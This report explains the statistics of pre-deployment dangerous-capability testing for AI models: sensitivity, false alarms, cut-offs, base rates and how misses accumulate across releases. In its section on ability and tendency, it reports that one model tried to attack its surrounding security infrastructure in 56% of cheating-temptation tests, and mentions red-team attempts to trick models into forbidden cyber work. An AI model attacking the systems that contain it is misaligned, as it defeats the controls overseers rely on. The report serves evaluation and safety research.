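# How often can tests for dangerous AI capabilities afford to miss? The statistics of pre-deployment screening

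## What are capability evaluations meant to catch, and what counts as a miss?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause a catastrophe, such as coaching a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that control a power grid. Developers run these tests before releasing a model and often during training, and government institutes and independent groups run others. If the results show that a model has the ability, it needs stronger safeguards or stays unreleased. Otherwise, it can be released with lighter safeguards. When the tests miss an ability, the model may therefore reach the public without the stronger safeguards it needed.

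### What the tests consist of

Testing starts from a scenario of harm. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers work with specialists to determine how an attack might unfold and which abilities it would require. This process is called threat modelling. In their safety frameworks, developers also set capability thresholds, which are the levels of a dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or withholds release.

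*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the main methods as automated assessments, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials. Some automated assessments are question sets, for instance on virology. Others are agent tasks, in which the model receives software tools and works alone toward a goal, such as finding a flaw in a program and writing code that exploits it. In red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and see how far they can get with the model's help. An uplift trial compares people who have the model with similar people who have only internet search.

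Automated tests are quick but often give an incomplete picture. Trials with people cost more but are more realistic, and the degree of realism can change the result. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A separate trial put 153 participants in a real laboratory and found that access to mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether they completed the multistage work.

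Developers do not run every test on every model. If a new model scores consistently below an already released one on biology benchmarks, it may need no further testing. Otherwise, testers can identify a bottleneck, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skills, and test whether the model removes it. The most demanding approach simulates a long part of the attack as one continuous sequence, with and without the model.

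### From a result to a decision

Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic described in a September 2026 system card (the document that accompanies a release), provides a biological example. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses "CB-1" if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and deploy known kinds of weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses "CB-2" if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel weapon with that potential.

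The tests ranged from virology questions to an RNA design challenge with scores from 57 human participants for comparison. Experts also used the model to plan attacks and rated its help. The biologists' median rating was 2, which on Anthropic's scale means the model "saves expert meaningful time, fills gaps in adjacent domains"; one chemist gave it 0. Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross CB-2, citing its weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take significant expertise to notice. Anthropic could not be fully confident either way about CB-1, so it treated the model as having the ability and protected it with classifiers that screen conversations in real time, access controls, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It released the same weights as Fable 5.1, which is available to everyone and blocks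 high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and as Mythos 5.1, which relaxes some of those blocks for vetted users.

No formula turned the scores into the verdict. When the next version came out two months later, Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the new version had not reached CB-2, but asked what higher score would have counted.

In the cyber example, the verdict was the opposite. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI classes a model as Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. OpenAI paused internal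 work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and kept testing.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a set of 20 more recently disclosed vulnerabilities, on which Astra also far outperformed its predecessor. In expert-led tests, it combined previously unknown flaws to fully compromise a hardened browser. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that the model had met the Critical threshold and reported that the company had delayed parts of its development and release to strengthen its protections. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release.

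A positive finding need not stop a release. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may release a model that reaches the lower "High" threshold only after it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces parts of the regulation in California, New York and the European Union back to company frameworks like this one.

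### Ability, tendency and safeguards

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a model's capabilities, or what it can do, from its propensities, or what it tends to do. OpenAI measured both for Astra, along with how well its safeguards hold. The exploit tests measured capabilities. To test safeguards, the company tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden cyber work, and Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. To test propensities, OpenAI gave both models very hard tasks and a tempting chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Astra behaved better than its predecessor, but its capabilities still made it the more dangerous model, and neither finding cancels the other.

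A capability evaluation is meant to measure the best performance anyone can get out of a model, but safeguards can make that performance look lower than it is. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that Fable and Mythos are one underlying model. Yet Anthropic reported that on cyber tests in June 2026, Fable 5 performed about as well as an older, weaker model, because its classifiers detected the cyber work and passed it to that older model. Mythos 5 scored far higher. A tester who had seen only Fable would have badly underestimated what the underlying model can do. Developers therefore often test a "helpful-only" version, which they have not trained to refuse. Anthropic used one for much of its biological testing of Mythos 5.1, and even that version occasionally refused.

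### Misses and false alarms

A positive case is a model paired with a dangerous capability that it actually has, at or above the threshold. One model can supply several positive cases. Mythos 5.1, for example, is a separate candidate for CB-1, CB-2 and cyber. A miss, or false negative, is a positive case that the evaluation places below the threshold. The table shows 200 hypothetical pairings of a model with a capability.

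| | Evaluation flags it | Evaluation passes it |
|---|---|---|
| **At or above the threshold** (20 positive cases) | 16 catches | 4 misses |
| **Below the threshold** (180 cases) | 18 false alarms | 162 correct passes |

Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of positive cases that the whole evaluation catches, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. The miss rate is 1 − *s*, or 20%. The false alarm rate, *f*, is the share of below-threshold cases that the evaluation flags, 18 out of 180, or 10%. The base rate, *b*, is the share of all cases that are positive, 20 out of 200, also 10%.

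The miss rate is not the chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous. That chance depends on the base rate too:

P(dangerous | passed) = *b*(1 − *s*) / [*b*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)]

In the table, 4 of the 166 models that pass are dangerous, or about 2.4%. If the base rate were 50% and the test were unchanged, that share would be about 18%. As models improve and more of them have dangerous capabilities, a model that passes the same test is more likely to be dangerous.

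The table's "flags" column also includes precautionary cases, such as when Anthropic treats a model as CB-1 without being sure, or OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical ability. In these cases, the company accepts a possible false alarm to avoid a possible miss.

Sensitivity differs from the success rate, *p*, which is the probability that a model succeeds on one attempt at a task under stated conditions. A model that writes a working exploit once in fifty attempts has a success rate of 2%, but it may still be well over the threshold because an attacker can keep trying. An evaluation that allows it thousands of attempts will almost certainly catch it. An evaluation can also miss a model with a 90% success rate if it doesn't include the relevant task.

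### Why a failure proves less than a success

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that a completed task gives testers only a lower bound on a model's ability. A decision to release with light safeguards needs an upper bound, which a failed test does not provide. Further training, better tools or a new way of prompting might turn the failure into a success, and testers have no principled way to tell when they have reached the model's best. The paper cites GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of a set of software flaws in one benchmark, then 71% on a single attempt after other researchers gave it better tools.

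Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception in principle. If the concern is human misuse, testers only need to find the most that attackers could get the model to do. They might find this first if they have advantages that attackers lack, such as helpful-only versions of the model or permission to train it for the dangerous task. They largely lose this advantage if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. The advantage also helps little with a model that acts on its own, because such a model might use abilities that no human tester had found.

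METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, gave Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve, and METR reported that it could not bound the model's abilities with this set. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was likely unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment largely on evidence other than the scores, including the trend across earlier models, weaknesses it had observed and information from Anthropic.

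The asymmetry can be expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a result is if the model is dangerous than if it is not. For a pass, the ratio is (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*), which in the table is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. The odds of danger were 1 to 9 before the evaluation, and a pass cuts them to about 1 to 40. With a sensitivity of 99.9%, a pass would cut them to about 1 to 8,100. So the claim that "a failure proves little" assumes that *s* is low or unknown. A failed test does not reveal *s*, but testers may be able to measure it another way, for example by running the evaluation on models that they know to have the ability. To the extent that they can, Barnett and Thiergart's "cannot" looks too strong.

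Successes can also mislead. Leaked answers can produce a false success, which is why OpenAI used fresh vulnerabilities. Even a real success only shows ability at the task tested, which may fall short of the ability the threshold describes, as writing a good protocol falls short of growing a virus. The laboratory trial's negative result applies to models from mid-2025 and cannot set an upper limit on what later models can do.

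### The four links of a catch

For testing to catch a positive case, several things have to go right in order:

1. **Tested (T).** The evaluation includes a pathway to harm on which the model really has the ability.
2. **Elicited (E).** The testers' prompts, tools, computing budget and training bring the ability out, so that the model can succeed under test conditions.
3. **Shown (D).** The testers run enough trials for the success to appear.
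4. **Acted on (A).** The people in charge recognise what the result means, and they add the safeguards or withhold release.

Even when a test is scored correctly, an evaluation can fail because of how the test was designed or how its result was used. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) lists tests that omit a relevant ability and tests that assess components separately when the danger lies in their combination. Barnett and Thiergart add that a language model trained on genomic data might spot biological threats that no human thought to test for. Decision-makers may also misread a correct result or let other priorities override it. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group reviews the findings and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. This report deliberately uses "evaluation" more broadly than usual to include the decision, because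 a correct score that changes nothing leaves the public as exposed as if no test had been run.

Now consider only positive cases. By the definition of conditional probability, the chance that T and E both happen is P(T) × P(E | T), where the vertical bar means "given that". Applying the same step twice more gives the sensitivity of the whole process:

*s* = P(T) × P(E | T) × P(D | T, E) × P(A | T, E, D)

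Each probability in the formula must be conditional on the earlier links, so the links need not be independent. An ability that takes unusual prompting to bring out may appear in few attempts even with that prompting. The chance that enough trials reveal it must therefore be estimated from cases in which testers had already elicited the ability, rather than from easy cases. A developer can also flag a model as a precaution when no test has shown the ability. The product of the probabilities covers only what testing catches without such precautionary flags.

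No factor can exceed 1, so *s* can't be higher than the smallest factor. Running ten times as many trials won't help with a pathway that nobody tested. If each of the four factors is slightly below 1, the overall miss rate is at most the sum of their shortfalls, and very close to it. A developer who sets a maximum miss rate is in effect limiting the combined shortfall of the threat modellers, the testers and the executives who read the results.

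## Where should the line between "dangerous" and "not dangerous" be set?

Testers cannot directly measure the ability that a capability threshold describes, so they score models on related tasks. Someone must then choose a cut-off, the score at which the developer will act. Lowering the cut-off catches more of the dangerous models but also flags more of the harmless ones. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s to study radar receivers and people listening for faint tones, describes how much of one error testers must accept to reduce the other.

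### How misses trade against false alarms

Suppose an evaluation gives each model a single score. Scores will vary among harmless models, meaning those below the threshold, because some are nearly dangerous and others happen to be strong on the test material. On a chart, their scores form a hump, and the dangerous models' scores form another hump further to the right. Where the humps overlap, a score could have come from either kind of model.

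In the simplest version, both humps are normal curves (the familiar bell shape) with a standard deviation of 1. The harmless models average 0 and the dangerous ones average *d′*, pronounced "d-prime", so *d′* is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. If testers flag every score above a cut-off *c*, then

*f* = 1 − Φ(*c*)  and  1 − *s* = Φ(*c* − *d′*)

where *f* is the false alarm rate, 1 − *s* is the miss rate, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *z*.

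At *d′* = 2, a cut-off halfway between the averages misses 16% of dangerous models and flags 16% of harmless ones. To miss only 1%, testers must lower the cut-off to −0.33. That is below the average score of harmless models, so it flags 63% of them. The table gives the false alarm rate for each miss rate.

| Miss rate | False alarms at *d′* = 2 | False alarms at *d′* = 3 | False alarms at *d′* = 4 |
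|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 63% | 25% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 86% | 54% | 18% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the same trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false alarm rate as the cut-off moves from very high, where testers flag nothing, to very low, where they flag everything. A useless test gives a straight diagonal line. The larger *d′* is, the more the curve bows towards the top left corner, where testers catch every dangerous model and raise no false alarms.

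Changing the cut-off moves a developer along one curve, and reaching a higher curve takes a better test, with more relevant tasks or stronger elicitation. A developer that promises to "be more cautious" could mean either change, but while its test stays weak, more caution can only mean more false alarms. A weak test may still look respectable. At *d′* = 2, a randomly chosen dangerous model outscores a randomly chosen harmless one 92% of the time, yet the test must flag most harmless models to get its miss rate down to 1%.

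Combining tests can raise *d′*. Two tests with *d′* = 2 and unrelated errors combine into one with *d′* of about 2.8, which cuts the false alarm rate at a 1% miss rate from 63% to 31%. Reaching *d′* = 4 takes four such tests. The gain disappears if the tests fail in the same way, as two question sets might if neither covers laboratory skill.

These figures depend on the bell curves. A miss rate of 0.1% depends on the far left tail of the dangerous models' curve, and testers have seen far too few dangerous models to know the shape of that tail. *d′* also depends on the models being tested as well as the test. Almost any test separates a very dangerous model from a feeble one, but new models are often close to the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) acknowledges that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach the threshold.

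### What a miss is worth

Where to put the cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let C(miss) be the extra harm from passing a dangerous model instead of flagging it, and C(false alarm) the loss from flagging a harmless one. Suppose a model's score leaves a probability *q* that it is dangerous. On average, passing it costs *q* × C(miss), and flagging it costs (1 − *q*) × C(false alarm). Flagging is therefore cheaper when

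*q* / (1 − *q*) > C(false alarm) / C(miss)

By Bayes' theorem, the odds on the left equal the odds before the test, *b*/(1 − *b*), multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the score, where *b* is the base rate. Dividing both sides by the earlier odds gives the rule:

flag when the likelihood ratio > (1 − *b*) × C(false alarm) / [*b* × C(miss)]

Call the right-hand side β. With the two bell curves, the likelihood ratio of a score *x* is exp(*d′x* − *d′*²/2), which rises steadily with *x*. The rule therefore comes down to a single cut-off:

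*c* = *d′*/2 + ln(β)/*d′*

Suppose that 5% of models are dangerous, a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and *d′* = 2. Then β is 0.95/(0.05 × 1,000) = 0.019, and the best cut-off is about −0.98. At that cut-off, the evaluation misses about 0.14% of dangerous models and flags about 84% of harmless ones. In the next table, the base rate stays at 5% and only how bad a miss is changes.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Misses and false alarms at *d′* = 2 | Misses and false alarms at *d′* = 4 |
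|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% and 9% | 3% and 1.5% |
| 100 | 3% and 43% | 0.8% and 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.14% and 84% | 0.14% and 16% |

Nobody knows how many times worse it is to miss a catastrophically dangerous model than to flag a safe one, and people whose estimates differ by a factor of ten will want different cut-offs. A better test narrows the gap between those cut-offs, from 1.15 standard deviations at *d′* = 2 to half that at *d′* = 4.

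Put more simply, if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should flag any model whose probability of being dangerous exceeds about one in a thousand. "We cannot rule it out" is the same kind of rule, but it doesn't specify the probability.

The best cut-off also depends on the base rate. If half of all models were dangerous and each kind of error were given the same weight as before, the best cut-off would flag over 99% of harmless models, so the developer might as well skip the test and apply the safeguards to every model.

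### The case against a very strict line

If the cut-off is so strict that the test flags 84% of harmless models, a flag carries little information. In the example, a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous before the test and a 5.9% chance after being flagged. People who see many false alarms may stop acting on flags, and so deploy dangerous models that the test correctly flagged.

The test also reduces the total loss only slightly. Suppose there are 1,000 cases and all losses are measured in false alarms. Flagging every model gives a loss of 950. Using the best cut-off at *d′* = 2 lowers this by only 9%, to about 867, of which 795 is false alarms and the rest comes from a small expected number of misses. At *d′* = 4 the total falls to about 218. When a miss is so much worse than a false alarm, a developer with a mediocre test gains far more from improving the test than from fine-tuning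 the cut-off.

False alarms also do harm, because the same abilities help defenders. CSIS warns against over-restricting AI with cyber skills, citing systems in a US government competition that found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches. After OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026, the AI company Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours rather than days. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI expected its safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they could interrupt work that had no apparent link to cybersecurity.

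How much a false alarm matters depends on how the developer responds to it. Cancelling a harmless model is expensive, but adding a filter that blocks a narrow range of requests costs much less. A developer that responds with a filter can therefore accept the extra false alarms that come with a low cut-off.

A flag can also lead to another test. In the example, a model that passes the strict screen has only about a 1 in 2,200 chance of being dangerous, so the developer can clear it with some confidence and save the expensive tests for the flagged models. This works only if the follow-up tests are good, because they can still miss a dangerous model that the screen caught.

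Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a similar choice about individual requests rather than whole models. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because it calculated that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed general access by weeks or months. In August 2026 it introduced a retrained filter that diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Anthropic attributes the reduction to the new filter being better at distinguishing benign requests from risky ones, which here means a higher *d′*. It checked that the new filter still generally catches harmful requests but gives no miss rates for either version, so some of the reduction could have come from a looser cut-off. Fable 5 still diverts requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic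 concedes that it isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

### "Cannot rule out" in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of stronger safeguards for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could give such help, but it explained that its policy required the safeguards for any model it had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below that threshold. In effect, the policy set a low cut-off for treating a model as dangerous.

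In one of the main tests, groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic reported that people with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. By Anthropic's analysis, a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 fell below 2.8, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out the danger. That was reasonable, given how noisy the trial was. Anthropic put an uncertainty of 13 points on both averages, and the ratio would have passed 2.8 if the internet-only group had averaged 22% instead of 25%.

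Other tests of the same model gave conflicting results, so Anthropic had to weigh several scores rather than compare one score with one cut-off, as in the textbook picture. On two long virology tasks, a score below 50% counted as evidence against the ability, a score above 80% counted as evidence for it, and anything in between called for more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. It beat the experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, short of the cut-off of 27. A virology quiz no longer helped, because even the previous model had passed its cut-off.

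The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 also scored in the middle zone on both virology tasks (55% and 63.5%), but those scores alone did not trigger the precaution. Anthropic released it under the ordinary safeguards, citing a ratio of 1.70 in the planning trial and experts' judgment that it was clearly weaker than Opus 4.

Anthropic would accept a false alarm because the harm it feared was much greater than the burden of the safeguards. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company's Jared Kaplan gave the example of a novice terrorist like Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, getting help to make a far more destructive weapon. The new filters required a moderate amount of extra computing, blocked a narrow range of content and allowed exemptions for vetted users. Anthropic could also remove the protections if further testing showed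 that Opus 4 did not need them.

Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI rated it "High" for biological and chemical risk without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, gave the agent ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature. The agent answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5, but on a set of hard virology questions the agent did no better than o3. Experts who tried it thought it could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience, but it also made errors that could set semi-experienced users back by months.

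OpenAI's main argument was that its earlier models had already been close to the High threshold, and that several later improvements, each of which looked minor, could together carry a model over it. Comparing each model only with the one before it can miss this. If every step is too small for the test to detect, every model in the series passes, including one that is well over the threshold.

An OpenAI researcher quoted by Fortune (2025) said releasing the agent without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the rating as a model for the industry.

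### What the companies do in 2026

OpenAI extended the same reasoning to cybersecurity in February 2026, when it first treated a coding model as High in that field. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* again explains that the company could not rule out that level of capability. By July, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI was treating all three models in a new family, including the two cheaper ones, as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

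OpenAI's early flag on Astra was correct, and it led to stricter controls during the 25 days before the company confirmed the Critical rating. But one correct flag is little evidence of how often such flags are wrong, since a very low cut-off also produces correct flags. Errors are hard to count because, once safeguards are in place, nobody sees what the unprotected model would have enabled.

By November, OpenAI was making firmer statements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra "meets" the High threshold for AI self-improvement. It was the first model released outside the company to do so. It also met Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. Mowshowitz doubted that it deserved a Critical rating in biology but could not confidently rule it out. In 2025, similar doubt about the High threshold had been enough for OpenAI to apply the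 High rating.

In 2025, when the result for Opus 4 was unclear, Anthropic applied the higher level of protection. When the result for Mythos 5 was unclear, it judged that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The two decisions differed less in practice, because Anthropic restricted Mythos 5's biology work anyway, and it kept the same biological safeguards for Fable 5.1.

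*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the way thresholds like CB-2 are defined makes a verdict of "not crossed" more likely. A developer can show that a model has not crossed the threshold by naming one missing step, but showing that it has crossed requires evidence that the model comes close to producing a weapon from start to finish, which nobody can ethically test. This has an effect like that of a high cut-off, even if everyone acts in good faith. The essay proposes warning levels between the main thresholds, based on things a developer can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model's help or how much human correction the model needs.

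Committing to such triggers in advance would fix the cut-off and make an awkward result harder to explain away. It would not change *d′*, which is how well the measurements separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

To rely less on the line for automated AI research, Anthropic committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. In February 2026, it reported in the change log of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold. But it said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like, which was why it had made the commitment.

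In May, Anthropic also revised the definition of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A change like that alters which models count as dangerous, so miss rates from before and after it are not directly comparable.

### When the person reading expects to find nothing

Many of these verdicts depend on people reading what a model wrote. In an outside review, MCNAIR found that Anthropic's CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.1 rested mostly on work with human testers. Human readers also apply a cut-off between "dangerous" and "not dangerous", and it can shift without their noticing.

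*Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, 2005) describes an experiment modelled on airport baggage screening. Volunteers looked for tools among overlapping pictures of other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also gave up searching sooner when tools were rare.

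Further experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in 2007 traced the effect to a shift in the searchers' cut-off, with no change in their *d′*. The Bayes rule predicts a shift in this direction for anyone who treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. At *d′* = 2, a searcher trying to make as few mistakes as possible would miss 16% of targets when half the images contain one, and 90% when one in a hundred does. Minimizing the number of mistakes is disastrous where a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

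Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe reported that radiologists missed 30% of breast cancers when the test cases were mixed into ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and 12% when half the cases had cancer. But Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that people who could correct a hasty answer rarely missed rare targets.

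Reading test transcripts is most like these searches when reviewers go through thousands of runs and almost none contains a success. In that case, reviewers probably also tend to miss more, but the percentages do not carry over, because reading an argument is a different task from glancing at an image. The effect should be weaker for a small panel of experts. The seven specialists who examined ChatGPT agent each spent three to five hours with it and could return to a doubtful answer. They also had reason to expect trouble, because the model's predecessors were already close to the line.

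Developers could measure the effect by adding varying numbers of transcripts of known successes to the pile. The 2007 experiments by Wolfe and colleagues also suggest a quick countermeasure. Short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback helped searchers keep a suitable cut-off when they went back to looking for rare targets.

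## How do misses add up across many models and releases?

Developers and institutes judge dozens of models a year, each for several dangerous capabilities, so misses accumulate. This happens even with an evaluation that catches nine out of ten dangerous models, which may look dependable when there is only one model to judge.

### The arithmetic of many cases

Assume for now that evaluators catch every positive case with the same probability *s*, and that a miss in one case makes a miss in another neither more nor less likely. They catch two cases in a row with probability *s* × *s*, and all *N* cases with probability

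P(no miss) = *s*ᴺ

If δ (delta) is the highest acceptable probability of at least one miss, *s*ᴺ must be at least 1 − δ, so

*s* ≥ (1 − δ)^(1/*N*)

When δ is small, this is almost the same as requiring a miss rate of δ/*N*. Keeping the overall risk at 5% across 100 positive cases requires a miss rate of no more than about 0.05% per case, or 1 in 2,000.

| Positive cases (*N*) | Sensitivity needed for a 95% chance of no miss | Allowed miss rate | Chance of no miss if *s* is 99% |
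|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.5% | about 1 in 200 | 90% |
| 100 | 99.95% | about 1 in 2,000 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 99.995% | about 1 in 20,000 | 0.004% |

A miss rate of δ/*N* keeps the chance of at least one miss at or below δ, even if misses are related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. If misses tend to occur together, evaluators can achieve the same δ with a somewhat higher miss rate.

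*N* counts positive cases, which are usually far fewer than the tests. A harmless model doesn't add to *N* because it has no dangerous capability to miss, though it can set off a false alarm. Five tests of one model for one capability add at most one case, because together they form one evaluation with one sensitivity. *N* rises when developers release more models or when a larger share of those models is dangerous.

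### A year of releases

Recent counts suggest about 50 major releases a year. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) counted 23 flagship releases from seven developers between January and mid-July 2026, a pace of a little over 40 a year, compared with 24 in 2025 and 12 in 2024. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, lists 8 flagships from Anthropic, 6 from OpenAI and at least 28 from ten Chinese developers by 22 September, or about 58 a year without Google, xAI or Meta.

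Other counting rules give different totals. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable models for 2025, but a model can qualify through citations or historical significance as well as performance. By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group, had found 33 models that took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, counting variants of the same model as one. Segreto counts models launched together as one release, although OpenAI gave each of the three GPT-5.6 models its own High rating. When misses are added up, a variant should count separately if it could have a dangerous ability that the other variants lack. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so they count once.

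If evaluators test 50 models for five dangerous capabilities in a year, and 10% of the 250 pairings are positive cases, there are 25 positive cases to catch. Evaluators who catch 90% of positive cases should expect 2.5 misses that year, and the chance that they miss none is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. For a 95% chance of a year without misses, they would need a sensitivity of 99.8%.

The result does not depend much on the exact number of models. With only 30 models, the chance of at least one miss is still 79%, and with 95 it is over 99%. The assumption that 10% of pairings are positive matters more. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as dangerous in three areas. If half of all pairings were positive, the same evaluators would miss 12 or 13 cases a year. The number of large models is also growing. Extrapolating current trends, Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations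 by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030.

Many positive cases are easy to catch, however. Once a developer has given a model a dangerous rating, it can give a stronger successor the same rating with hardly any testing. The difficult cases are the first models to cross a threshold and models from developers with no earlier dangerous rating. If average sensitivity stays the same, having some easy cases doesn't reduce the chance of missing at least one. Suppose evaluators are certain to catch 15 of the 25 cases and have a 75% chance of catching each of the other ten. Their average sensitivity is still 90%, but the chance of catching all 25 falls from 7% to under 6%.

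### When misses cluster

We have so far treated each miss as independent of the others, but in practice many evaluations in the same period share tools, question sets and ideas about how to bring out a model's best performance. Evaluators may therefore miss no dangerous models if those methods are strong, but will miss several if they are weak.

The beta-binomial model describes this kind of clustering. Each testing regime, meaning a set of evaluations with the same methods, has its own miss rate, which applies to every case in the regime. These rates are drawn at random from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *a* and *b*. The average miss rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the correlation between any two cases in the same regime is 1/(*a* + *b* + 1). For an average miss rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.1, *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 8.1. Most regimes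 then have a low miss rate, but about one in twenty misses more than 30% of positive cases.

If all 25 cases in the year fall under one regime, the chance of no miss is

P(no miss) = (8.1/9) × (9.1/10) × (10.1/11) × … × (32.1/33) ≈ 0.28

Each factor is the chance of catching the next case after catching all the earlier ones. This chance rises from 90% to 97% because each catch is evidence that the regime is good.

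| 25 positive cases, average sensitivity 90% | Independent misses | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected misses | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Chance of none | 7% | 28% |
| Chance of six or more | 3% | 14% |

Years with no misses and years with many misses both become more common. If five developers each have their own regime and five positive cases, misses cluster less and the chance of no miss is about 11%.

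Clustering also makes a clean record less reassuring. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the average sensitivity is 90% or 99%, and learns that evaluators missed none of 25 positive cases. If misses are independent, that record is about 11 times as probable at 99% as at 90%. With a correlation of 0.1, it is only about 3 times as probable, because clustered misses often leave a year without any, even at 90% sensitivity. In practice the regulator would know even less, because there may be misses that nobody has noticed yet.

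Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes the same effect within a single test, where prompts written from one template tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians often correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each cluster and ρ is the correlation. With 25 cases and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, which leaves about seven independent cases. With seven cases, the simple formula gives a 48% chance of no miss, compared with 28% under the beta-binomial model. Kaur warns that the shortcut is approximate and recommends the beta-binomial model.

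### What a second evaluator adds

A developer can lower the miss rate by having a second team test the same model. If each team misses 10% of positive cases and their misses are independent, both teams miss 1% of cases (10% × 10%). In the example year, that would raise the chance of no miss from 7% to 78%.

This works only if the developer acts when either team finds the capability. If it waits until both do, it will miss 19% of positive cases, nearly twice as many as with one team. Acting on either result also produces more false alarms. If each team wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, again independently, the pair will flag 19%.

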